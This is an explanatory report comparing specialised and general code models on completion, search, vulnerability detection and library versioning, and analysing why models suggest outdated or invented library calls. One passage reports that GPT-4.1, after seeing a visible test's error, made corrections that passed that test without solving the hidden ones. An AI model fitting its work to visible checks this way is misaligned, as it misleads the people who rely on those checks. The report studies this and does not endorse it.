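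Specialised code models vary widely in how well they complete code. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared Mellum, which has 4 billion parameters, with other code models of 1.5 to 8 billion, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Their main score is the share of a completion's lines that closely match the real code before the first mismatch. Mellum scored 0.69, DeepSeek-Coder 5.7B 0.62 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B 0.19. The smaller 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Coder did better than the 7B, at 0.29. The researchers suspect that larger models write past the end of the block that the programmer is working on. Mellum did the same until they fine-tuned it to fill realistic gaps in code, such as a whole loop body, which cut its average completion from 16 lines to 7 or 8.

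That benchmark is JetBrains' own and matches how it trained Mellum. On the public gap-filling test, which runs the code, the same version of Mellum solved 54% of the problems, while DeepSeek-Coder solved 75%. A model that stops at the right place is more pleasant to type with, but it isn't necessarily better at writing correct code.

Companies were still building separate models for code completion and editing in late 2026. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a single model that completes code at the cursor and suggests edits nearby and further away in the file. *Diff Diffusion* (2026) tested a model that predicts edits by diffusion, refining many tokens together instead of writing them one after another. In a live trial, users accepted about the same share of its suggestions as they did from a conventional model, and its median delay was 39%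 lower.

Another reason for Google to use a custom model is that its engineers use internal libraries that outside models were not trained on. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Google's engineers accept 45% of the suggestions from Smart Paste, a feature that adapts pasted code to the code around it. About 58% of the generated characters are still there half an hour later.

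Nearly all of these figures come from companies describing their own products. The figures are consistent on the main point, though, and the companies could have saved money by using a general model. Programmers seldom have to choose a completion model themselves, because the editor usually determines it.

### Code search

Ordinary text search works well when the programmer knows a function's name. It fails when someone asks where the program retries failed payments and the function is called `resubmit_charge`. An embedding model deals with this by turning each piece of text or code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The search tool computes the embeddings of all the code in advance. It then computes one for the question, q, and ranks each piece of code, d, by the cosine of the angle between the two:

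cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

Some tools then pass the best matches to a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate together. Coding agents use this kind of search too, so a poor embedding model can leave an agent working on the wrong file.

In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested eleven embedding models from 2025 and early 2026 on solutions to programming-contest problems in five languages. They rewrote the problems to make memorised answers less useful, and counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. The models had to find a solution from a description, the description that fits a program, and a program's translation into another language. The table gives their nDCG@10 scores, which are higher when correct results are nearer the top of the first ten. With one correct result at rank r, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), or 1 for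 first place and 0.5 for third.

| Embedding model | Kind | Parameters | Description to code | Code to description | Code to code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | General | Not published | 0.434 | 0.813 | 0.698 | 0.637 |
| C2LLM-7B | Specialised | 7 billion | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.659 | 0.629 |
| C2LLM-0.5B | Specialised | 0.5 billion | 0.430 | 0.753 | 0.656 | 0.603 |
| Jina-code 0.5B | Specialised | 0.5 billion | 0.386 | 0.755 | 0.677 | 0.588 |
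| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | General | 4 billion | 0.390 | 0.728 | 0.392 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | General | 8 billion | 0.328 | 0.660 | 0.320 | 0.481 |

Among the models that anyone can download, C2LLM-0.5B beat a general model sixteen times its size. Most of its advantage was in code-to-code search, which Xue and colleagues attribute to training on pairs of programs in different languages. Not all specialised models have that advantage. Xue and colleagues also class the F2LLM models as specialised, but the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334 and 0.383 on code-to-code search, no better than the Qwen3 models.

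The best model overall was nevertheless a general one, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which led by only 0.008. A team that can send its code to Google therefore has little reason to insist on a specialised model. A team that wants to run the search on its own computers should probably start with C2LLM-0.5B, which got 96% of the larger C2LLM's score with 7% of the parameters. Four of the paper's seven authors also worked on C2LLM, which is a reason to try a competitor as well.

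Contest solutions are short and self-contained, so results could differ on a large company codebase. Specialised training also left two problems unsolved on this benchmark. When a description search returned both a correct and a failed solution in the top ten, a failed one ranked higher more than half the time. And when Xue and colleagues replaced the long descriptions with keyword queries of about 19 tokens, no model scored above 0.015. Since every model did so badly, the queries may have been too vague to identify one problem, but programmers tend to type short queries.

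Adding a reranker didn't reliably improve search. All four ready-made rerankers lowered the scores for finding descriptions, by between 3% and 22%, and only one improved code-to-code search. Rerankers also add delay, so it makes sense to compare search results with and without one before adopting it.

### Finding vulnerabilities and reviewing changes

Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*, compared five pairs of specialised and general models on C and C++ functions from open-source projects. The models had to decide whether a function was vulnerable, how severe the flaw was and how hard it would be to exploit. Each pair did this after fine-tuning, with a prompt alone, and with a prompt that included two or three examples. That makes 45 comparisons, and the specialised model was ahead in 24 of them. (It may have been 25, because two of the study's tables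 disagree about one result.)

Several of these pairs were badly matched, so the even split could still hide a real effect. Mistral's specialised model had 22 billion parameters and its general one had 7 billion. The pair behind the best-known result, that DeepSeek R1 beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2, was also badly matched. "R1" here means an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the much larger R1. Sultana and colleagues list its opponent as a 6.7-billion-parameter model from November 2023, which fits the original DeepSeek-Coder better than V2. After fine-tuning, R1 scored 0.93 at detecting vulnerabilities and the older model scored 0.72. Fourteen months of progress and R1's training in reasoning could easily explain the gap. The specialised model was better at judging how hard a flaw is to exploit when the models were only prompted, with or without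 examples, although Sultana and colleagues claim that R1 won everything.

The fairest pair is Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which share a size, a maker and a release date. These are their scores for detecting and assessing vulnerabilities, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B (general) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (specialised) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, after fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Severity, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.80 |
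| Difficulty of exploiting, after fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Detection, prompt alone | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Detection, prompt with examples | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Here the general model did better when asked a question directly, which is how most teams will use a model. The specialised model was a slightly better starting point for further training.

Neither model was good enough to rely on without fine-tuning. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of vulnerabilities found):

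F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Half of the functions in the balanced test data were vulnerable. A program that called every function vulnerable would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67 on the vulnerable class. Eight of the ten models scored below that with a prompt alone. The dataset also contains wrong labels and presents each function in isolation, while many real vulnerabilities depend on how several functions interact. Models of late 2026 are far stronger than any in this study, so the study isn't a sound basis for choosing a model for a security audit.

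Reviewing a pull request involves more than spotting vulnerabilities, because the reviewer also has to judge whether the change does what was requested and belongs in the project. There are few direct comparisons of matched specialised and general models on code review. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex to review code in 2025, but GitHub now advertises OpenAI's general models for the same purpose, so vendors' practice doesn't favour specialised models either.

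A team can compare models for code review on its own past changes. It could collect 50 changes that turned out to contain a bug and 50 that caused no trouble, have each model review all of them, and count the bugs found and the false alarms. A model that finds 30 of the bugs and raises 20 false alarms has 60% precision and 60% recall. One that finds 35 but raises 200 false alarms will probably waste more time than it saves.

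### Requirements, design and explanation

General models should have an advantage where most of the work is in ordinary language, and the results of small studies tend to support this. In *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general Qwen2.5 models and specialised DeepSeek-Coder models on the same examples. Each model turned a short request into detailed requirements, then a formal design, then pseudocode and finally Python. They scored the results by similarity to reference answers.

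| Output and measure | Qwen2.5 1.5B (general) | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B (specialised) | Qwen2.5 7B (general) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, ROUGE | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.261 | 0.214 |
| Design, BLEU | 0.444 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.528 |
| Pseudocode, ROUGE | 0.162 | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.154 |
| Python, CodeBLEU | 0.270 | 0.297 | 0.292 | 0.286 |

The general models scored higher on everything except Python at the smaller size. But Qwen2.5 is newer than DeepSeek-Coder (September 2024 versus November 2023), and the Qwen models had already been trained to follow instructions, while the DeepSeek ones had not. GPT-4o wrote many of the reference answers, so a model could gain points by writing like GPT-4o. Xing and colleagues never ran the Python code. Their "exact match" scores are also hard to take literally. The larger Qwen model scored 0.42 on requirements but had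 a BLEU score of only 0.06 on the same documents, and literal matches on 42% of them would have made BLEU far higher.

Software projects also produce a lot of text that isn't code, such as bug reports and questions. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested whether models need special training to understand it. They continued pretraining 16 models, with 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of GitHub issues, Stack Overflow posts and similar text, with the code removed. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether an issue reports a bug or estimating how much effort a job will take.

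The extra training raised the average score by only 1.9 points, from 71.0% to 72.9%. Llama 3.2, one of the most recent general models in the test, did not improve; its 3-billion-parameter version went from 74.6% to 74.4%. Peña and Herbold suggest that such models had already seen plenty of this text on the web. The code models StarCoder2 7B and StarCoder2 3B improved more, by 7.3 and 2.2 points. StarCoder2 3B went from 1.4 points below Llama 3.2 3B to slightly above it, at 75.4%.

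These differences are small, and Peña and Herbold trained each model only once, so chance could account for many of them. The largest GPT-2, a general model from 2019, had the highest score before any extra training, at 75.5%. Evidently, a fine-tuned model doesn't need to be very capable to sort issues into categories. Discussing a design usefully probably takes a more capable model, and these scores don't measure how well a model can do that.

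For work that follows a fixed format, changing the process around the model may help more than changing the model. *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, by Wandabwa, Borman and colleagues, describes a workflow that converts diagrams of business processes into working software agents. The workflow is specialised through its steps rather than through a model trained on code. Its agents chose and used their tools correctly 9 to 20 percentage points more often than those produced by the general coding agents Roo and Cline, and the tokens used to generate them cost over 95% less.

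A strong general model is the sensible default for explaining code, mainly because a good explanation depends on clear writing and knowledge of the subject the program deals with, such as tax or medicine. The closest thing to a current comparison is the part of Xue and colleagues' benchmark in which a model matches a program with its description. Gemini Embedding 2 did best there, at 0.813, and the general Qwen3-Embedding-4B came much closer to the specialised models than it did in code-to-code search. However, recognising the right description is easier than writing one for a colleague who doesn't know the codebase.

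### Small models on one's own machine

Some teams run a model on their own computers to keep their code there or to work without an internet connection. The main limit is memory. The number of bytes a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at the usual 16 bits and 3.5 GB when compressed to 4 bits, plus some space for the text it is processing. Compression can make the answers slightly worse, so a fair comparison uses the same number of bits per parameter for both models.

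Completion can work with small models. JetBrains offers completion that runs entirely on the programmer's computer, using models of roughly 100 million parameters, about a fortieth the size of Mellum. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared the two in use. With the local models, the editor's completion features produced 25% of the characters in Python files and 42% in Java files. With Mellum, they produced 39% and 49%. In Java, programmers accepted 34% of suggestions from each. In Go, they accepted 42% of the local model's suggestions and 38% of Mellum's.

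A company can also run Mellum on its own server. JetBrains' *IDE Services 2025.6 Help* estimates that 500 users send two requests a second on average. An Nvidia A100 can handle no more than that, so requests would queue at busy times. An H100 can handle eleven a second, at about half a second per request.

For chat and other general help, the best evidence at equal size comes from the Qwen2.5 pair, where the general 7B model did better at vulnerability detection when it had only a prompt. But the pair is old, and vulnerability detection is a narrow test. Results from much larger models in the next Qwen generation don't settle the question either. In the agent tests by Mateega and colleagues, the general Qwen3 Max solved 65.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and Qwen3 Coder solved 57.5%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points.

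Newer small models mix general and code training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) calls JetBrains' latest model a general-purpose successor to Mellum. JetBrains trained it from scratch on web text, mathematics and code, and raised the share of code from 23% in the first phase to 59% in the last. Its 12 billion parameters need about 6 GB of memory at 4 bits, but it generates text much faster than most models of that size because it uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) reports that it performs about as well as similar-sized open models at more than twice the speed.

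Somebody with enough memory for two models could keep a small one for completion and a general or mixed one for questions. Excluding working memory, the 4-billion-parameter Mellum and a general 7B model would together take about 5.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on many laptops.

| Task | Favoured kind of model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completion while typing | Specialised, with training for completion in particular | Strong: GitHub, Cursor and JetBrains all built their own, though most figures are theirs |
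| Code search on one's own computers | Specialised embedding model | Moderate: one 2026 benchmark of contest code, models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Code search through an online service | Either; the general Gemini Embedding 2 scored highest by a hair | Moderate: the same benchmark |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Neither | Weak: models of 7 to 22 billion parameters from 2023 to January 2025, in uneven pairs |
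| Reviewing changes | Neither; test on past changes | Very weak: no direct comparison of matched models |
| Requirements and design | General | Weak: models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, scored by text similarity |
| Sorting issues and other project text | General, by a small margin | Weak: models of up to 7.2 billion parameters, one training run each |
| Explaining code | General | Very weak: indirect evidence from search models |
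| Small local model for completion | Specialised | Moderate: JetBrains' usage figures from 2025 |
| Small local model for questions | General or mixed | Weak: one well-matched pair from 2024 |

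## Why models recommend outdated library code

Language models recommend outdated library code for two main reasons. A library may replace a function after a model's training cut-off, so the training data has no examples of the new one. Or the library may replace it before the cut-off, but most of the code in the training data still uses the old one. Specialised code models and general models both have these problems because they learn about libraries largely from public code of all ages.

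### Why the old function wins

PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has replaced its function for solving least-squares problems twice. `torch.lstsq` replaced `torch.gels` in August 2019, and `torch.linalg.lstsq` replaced `torch.lstsq` in June 2021. A model whose training data ended in 2020 could not have learned the current name from that data.

A later training cut-off doesn't necessarily help, because old code stays on GitHub after a library changes. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which developers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls. Suppose public code contains 9,000 uses of a function when its replacement comes out, and programmers then add 500 uses of the new function every month and none of the old. It would take 18 months for the new function to appear as often as the old one. A model with a cut-off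 one year after the change would have trained on 9,000 old examples and 6,000 new ones.

Because of how models generate text, they can use an old function more often than their training data does. Suppose that in scripts of a certain kind, nine in ten training examples use `torch.lstsq`, and the model has learned that ratio exactly. After `torch.`, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the token that begins the old name and 0.1 to the token that begins the new one. If the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the model writes the old function every time.

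Random sampling changes this less than one might expect. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The old function's share is then

0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T)),

which is 90% at T = 1 and about 99% at T = 0.5.

Reinforcement learning probably does little to stop models from recommending outdated code. A deprecated function still works, so code that calls it can pass the tests and earn the full reward. Training tasks taken from a project's history usually need the library versions of that time, so training on them could even reward old usage.

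### How far behind the models are

Leading models are already months out of date when they are released. Willison noted an August 2025 cut-off for GPT-5.4 on the day it appeared in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra's April cut-off was four months old when OpenAI launched it on 8 September. The shortest gap in the table below is two months, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, down from four months in *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a new model in November, but the gap widened again because the company's *Models overview* gives that model the same June cut-off as Fable 5.1.

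| Model | Release | Training cut-off | Gap at release | Gap in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (specialised) | 5 February 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 5 months | 15 months |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2025 | 6 months | 15 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
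| GPT-6 Astra | 8 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |

The gap grows for as long as people use the model. GPT-5.3-Codex will be 19 months behind when OpenAI shuts it down in April 2027.

Published cut-offs can also be later than the point where a model's knowledge ends. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and looked for the point where their error rates rose. GPT-5.4's knowledge ended about where OpenAI said it did. Claude Opus 5 had a published cut-off of May 2026, but its knowledge, including of package versions, seemed no greater than that of earlier models with a January cut-off. These are one blogger's estimates, but they are a reason to test a model on a recent release of an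 important library before relying on the model's published cut-off.

Shankar also found that a model's knowledge fades gradually towards its cut-off, partly because the training data contains less about the last few months. People keep writing about an event, or using a new function, long after it appears, so some of that text is written after the cut-off.

Different parts of the training data can also have different ages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) probed models with successive versions of the same material and found that the models' effective cut-offs often differed from the reported ones. According to the research institute Ai2, one reason is that even a recent web crawl contains many outdated pages. Software that removes near-duplicates may also keep an older version of a page and discard the newer one.

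### Four faults that look alike

A wrong library call can have several causes, and a newer model doesn't fix all of them. The examples in this table come from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026).

| Fault | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated API | The code works, often with a warning | The `bw` parameter for violin plots in seaborn 0.13, which now has `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` |
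| Removed function | The code fails with the current version | An old setting for Flask's JSON encoder, which no longer exists in version 3.0 |
| Wrong version for the project | The code fails here but works elsewhere | `torch.special.log_ndtr` in a project that uses PyTorch 1.9, although the function arrived in 1.11 |
| Invented package or class | The installation or import fails | `OpenAIGym`, which a model tried to import from OpenAI's Python package |

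Deprecated functions are the easiest to overlook because they keep working until a later upgrade. A model with more recent training data should call fewer removed functions, but it may make more mistakes in a project that has to stay on an old version. In the PyTorch 1.9 example, the newer function is wrong, and the correct solution uses another library, SciPy.

### Old code leads to old functions

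The code around the cursor strongly affects which function a model uses. Wang and colleagues collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries: NumPy, Pandas, scikit-learn, SciPy, seaborn, TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers. They found 9,022 pieces of code in public repositories that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece off just before the call and had seven models write the next line.

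In 77% to 91% of completions, the models used neither function in the pair. The deprecated usage rate is the share of the remaining completions that used the old function.

| Model | Parameters | Deprecated usage rate in old code | Deprecated usage rate in current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M (specialised) | 350 million | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| CodeGen 2B (specialised) | 2 billion | 89.6% | 11.3% |
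| CodeGen 6B (specialised) | 6 billion | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (specialised) | 1.3 billion | 69.7% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 (specialised) | 3 billion | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama (specialised) | 7 billion | 86.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (general) | Not published | 85.7% | 17.8% |

The models used the deprecated function 70–90% of the time when the surrounding code was old and 9–18% of the time when it was current. The rates are much lower as a share of all completions. CodeLlama, for example, wrote a deprecated function in about 19% of completions in old code and 3% in current code.

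The models preferred the old functions in old code, even though the researchers found twice as much code with the new functions as with the old ones. This suggests that models don't simply repeat whatever is most common overall. They had evidently learned which variable names and calls tend to appear with each version. Some of the effect may also be memorisation, because the models had probably trained on many of the same files.

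To check the explanation, Wang and colleagues calculated the probability each of the six downloadable models assigned to the two function names, by adding the log probabilities of the names' tokens. The old name was significantly more probable in old code, and the new name in current code.

The rates also varied by library, from below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn to between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse PyTorch's old and new functions because they appear in similar code. That can't be the whole explanation, because models still used seaborn's deprecated functions in 20% to 60% of cases, even though its old and new code had the fewest names in common of any library. NumPy and seaborn each contributed only three pairs of functions, so a single unusual function could have changed their results considerably.

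The researchers tried two fixes on cases where a model had used a deprecated function in current code. Both need a list of deprecated functions and their replacements.

One fix inserts the new function's name into the line and has the model rewrite the rest of it. The model then called the right function in 85% to nearly 100% of cases, but the whole line matched the original programmer's in only 31% to 48%. Exact matches understate the success rate, because a different line can also be correct. However, new functions often need different arguments, so changing only the name can break the code. For example, `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its two matrices in the opposite order from `torch.lstsq`.

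The other fix is to add a comment with an instruction to use the new function, then have the model write the line again. The success rate ranged from 26% for the smallest CodeGen to 97% for GPT-3.5. However, a model that uses the new function can still call it incorrectly. GPT-3.5's line matched the original only 21% of the time, compared with 43% for CodeLlama.

All seven models are now very old, and the study never ran the code. It still shows how strongly existing code can influence a model's choice of function. A team using an AI tool to add to an old codebase can expect more outdated calls than a team starting a new project.

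### Writing code for a particular version

Many projects can't use the latest version of a library. GitChameleon 2.0 therefore tests whether a model can write code for a version named in the prompt. Its 328 Python problems cover 26 libraries, and each problem is about a documented change between versions. Hidden tests run the model's code with the specified version installed.

The library versions came out between 2014 and 2023, mostly from 2021 onwards. Misra and colleagues chose them so that most of the models would have seen them in training. The models have difficulty telling the versions apart, which is hard to learn from public code because a source file rarely states the library version it needs.

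Leading models of 2025 solved only 48–51% of the problems. They handled changes in a function's behaviour best, at 55–65%, and new features worst, at 25–50%. Problems on 2021 versions were about as hard as those on 2023 versions, so the age of a version mattered little once it was well inside the training period. A few failures would not have crashed a real program. For instance, one test rejected the seaborn parameter `bw` even though it was only deprecated.

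Misra and colleagues then gave the models more help. In one experiment, a search tool added the three most relevant pages of documentation to the prompt. In another, models that failed got a second attempt after seeing the error from one visible test.

| Model | Problem alone | With documentation | Second attempt after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
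| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 67.7% |

Documentation raised scores by 3 to 17 points. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best result with documentation, at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, so better retrieval might have helped more.

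Error messages helped every model in the table more than documentation did. With one error message, the small and cheap GPT-4.1-nano solved more problems than any model did with documentation. But the visible test also revealed part of what the hidden tests checked. After the error messages, GPT-4.1's score rose from 49% to 77% on the visible tests but only from 49% to 63% on the hidden tests, so some of its corrections evidently passed the visible test without solving the whole problem. Outside a benchmark, this method also requires a test that runs the outdated call.

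Asking models to reason step by step raised Llama 3.1's score from 30% to 37% but lowered that of OpenAI's o1 from 51% to 41%.

Agents did better when they could run their code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.7% of the problems with DuckDuckGo search and 55.3% when it could also run code. GPT-4o solved 49.1% with no tools, but only 24–34% as an agent with web search. The agent software may have caused part of that drop, but web access alone clearly wasn't enough. When GPT-4o could also run code, it solved between 33% and 50%, depending on the search tool.

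Ready-made coding assistants had mixed results, although they all had access to the internet and a terminal. Goose, an open-source agent, solved 55.5% of the problems with GPT-4.1, 7 percentage points more than the model alone. Claude Code solved 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model alone.

One case shows how a search can fail. The task was to calculate a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, with PyTorch 1.10. That version already had it as `torch.special.i0`. The coding agent Zencoder searched the web several times, couldn't confirm that the function was available, and wrote its own version. For large inputs it used the approximation

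I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx),

which is about 0.6% too low at x = 20, far outside the test's tolerance. Calling the function in the installed library would have settled the question immediately.

### Whether specialisation helped

Specialised training made no measurable difference in the closest comparison on GitChameleon 2.0. OpenAI's specialised model codex-mini, which was made from the general model o4-mini, solved 48.5% of the 328 problems. o4-mini solved 48.2%, one problem fewer.

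The other specialised models in the study had no equally good partner. All of these scores are with documentation.

| Model | Kind | Score with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | General | 52.4% |
| Codestral | Specialised | 46.0% |
| Devstral Small | Specialised | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 | General | 41.8% |
| Arcee Coder-Large | Specialised | 36.6% |
| OpenHands LM 32B | Specialised | 28.9% |

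Mistral makes the first three models in the table. Its general model did best, but it is probably much larger than the other two. The scores of Arcee Coder-Large and OpenHands LM may be too low for technical reasons. The search tool should have found the same pages for every model, but its recorded accuracy was lower in these two models' tests, so some of their runs may have failed.

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5, the only general model, had the highest deprecated usage rate across old and current code combined, at 37%. The specialised models ranged from 25% to 34%. This is weak evidence that specialisation reduces deprecated usage, because GPT-3.5 was also the only model that received the task as an instruction instead of continuing the code. StarCoder2, a specialised model, had nearly the same rate as GPT-3.5 in current code.

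Specialisation didn't help much, probably because more training on public code teaches a model about more functions but also adds more examples of outdated ones.

### Newer models

The newest models tested on GitChameleon 2.0 show uneven progress. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 55.2% of the problems, the highest score without extra help and 17 percentage points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43.6%, fewer than several older models. Both came out in December 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better at programming, so these scores shouldn't be taken as the current limit.

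Improvement in programming doesn't guarantee equal improvement in handling library versions. Across 12 earlier models, GitChameleon 2.0 scores had a moderate correlation of 0.68 with SWE-bench scores, but only 0.13 with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles.

In a more recent example, Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, to write a program that answers questions about a PDF. The program had to use LangChain, a fast-changing framework for building AI applications. Three of the program's import statements didn't work with the current version of LangChain because they tried to import real components from old locations.

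The example shows both causes of outdated code. LangChain moved its PDF loader to a separate package around the start of 2024, well before the model's cut-off, so the model had probably trained on examples of the new location but still used the old one. LangChain removed the old question-answering component from its main package in October 2025, after the cut-off, so more recent training data could have fixed that error.

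The same researchers found library errors in 84 of 100 programs that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written with LangChain and similar frameworks.

| Error | Number | Share of all 228 errors | Programs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong import path | 93 | 40.8% | 81 |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% | 54 |
| Invented package, module or class | 28 | 12.3% | 25 |
| Deprecated import | 17 | 7.5% | 17 |
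| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% | 9 |

84% would be much too high for ordinary code, because the researchers chose frameworks that change unusually fast. Not all of the errors are due to outdated knowledge, either. A missing import is usually a simple mistake, and an unused one does no harm. Their example of a deprecated import, `import openai`, still works with the current version of that package, but the older code that often follows it fails.

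### Packages that don't exist

A quarter of the programs that Majdoub and colleagues examined imported either an invented package or a non-existent part of a real one, such as `OpenAIGym`. The result doesn't show how often today's leading models do this.

Models invent names for much the same reason that they use old ones. They produce a likely continuation, and a name made from familiar parts can be likely even if nobody has ever used it. A model trained on little or no data about a new framework has learned few of its real names.

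Generated code can refer to a real library by a name that differs from the one used to install it. Majdoub and colleagues cite earlier research in which this prevented 4.6% of the libraries in generated code from being matched automatically to a package. For example, programmers import a popular image-processing library as `cv2` but install it as `opencv-python`. A tool that treats every mismatch as an invented library will therefore raise false alarms.

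An invented class usually causes an error that a developer can fix, but an invented package can be dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models often make up. Anyone who then follows the model's advice would install the malicious package without seeing an error.

Automatic repair can increase the risk of installing a malicious package. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that looks up documentation, checks the generated code and installs missing packages. It reduced library errors by 38% for GPT-5 and by 55% for Mistral. Before installing a package, the system checks that it exists on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, but a malicious package on PyPI would pass that check.

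## Getting current library code from a model

To get current library code from a model, give it the documentation for the version the project has installed, run the code it writes and send back any errors. The steps are the same for specialised and general models:

1. Read the installed version of the library from the project's lock file.
2. Find the documentation for that version or, for an upgrade, the migration guide.
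3. Ask for the code, and include the version number and the documentation in the prompt.
4. Run the code with deprecation warnings turned into errors.
5. Give the model the error messages and run its next attempt.

### A worked example

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to offer `scipy.histogram`, a copy of a NumPy function that sorts numbers into bins. SciPy deprecated the copy and later removed it. Suppose a programmer on a project that still uses an older SciPy wants a histogram of response times with a total area of 1. A model trained on old code may write `scipy.histogram(times, bins=20, normed=True)`.

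A lock file lists the exact version of every package in a project, while a requirements file may give only a range. In this project, the lock file lists SciPy 1.10.1 and NumPy 1.24.4. The programmer needs both version numbers because the replacement function is in NumPy.

Version numbers don't reliably show what has changed. SciPy warned that it would remove the function in version 2.0.0, but removed it during the 1.x series. The benchmark *LibEvoBench* (2026) therefore records breaking changes for each function separately, regardless of the version number.

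Running `help(numpy.histogram)` in Python prints the documentation for the installed version of NumPy. For NumPy 1.24, it lists a `density` parameter but not `normed`, which NumPy removed in that version. The programmer can then paste this text and the version numbers into the prompt and ask for the code.

If the model writes the old line anyway, running the script with `python -W error::DeprecationWarning -W error::FutureWarning report.py` should catch it. The command includes `FutureWarning` because some libraries, such as pandas, use it to announce deprecations. The run stops at SciPy's warning to use `numpy.histogram`. The programmer sends the warning to the model, which changes the function but keeps `normed=True`. That parameter causes an error in NumPy, so the programmer sends the new error, and the model writes `numpy.histogram(times, bins=20, density=True)`, which runs.

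Without the warning settings, the only error would have been about `normed`. The model could have corrected that and left `scipy.histogram` in place, and the code would have worked until the next SciPy upgrade. The settings can also stop a program because of a warning in a third-party library, in which case it helps to limit them to the project's own modules.

Code that runs can still be wrong. If the model had deleted `normed=True` instead of replacing it, the program would have returned counts rather than densities. A test that checks whether the bars' areas add up to 1 would catch this.

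When upgrading a library, it makes sense to run the tests under both the old and new versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does this in a benchmark called VersionExec. The benchmark excludes any task where GPT-5.4's unaided solution passes under both versions, because such a task can't reveal a version problem.

### Why the version number is not enough

Models gain very little from the version number alone. *LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 35,000 gaps in Python code, each requiring a library call. Much of the code came from GitHub projects that listed their library versions. The models received the surrounding code alone, then with a comment giving the library version, and then with both the version and three entries from that version's documentation.

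| Model and library | Code alone | With version number | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B (specialised), PyTorch | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B (general), PyTorch | 65.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o mini (general), PyTorch | 64.3 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| StarCoder2 7B (specialised), Matplotlib | 69.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B (general), Matplotlib | 60.2 | 61.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (general), Matplotlib | 52.5 | 53.1 | 66.7 |

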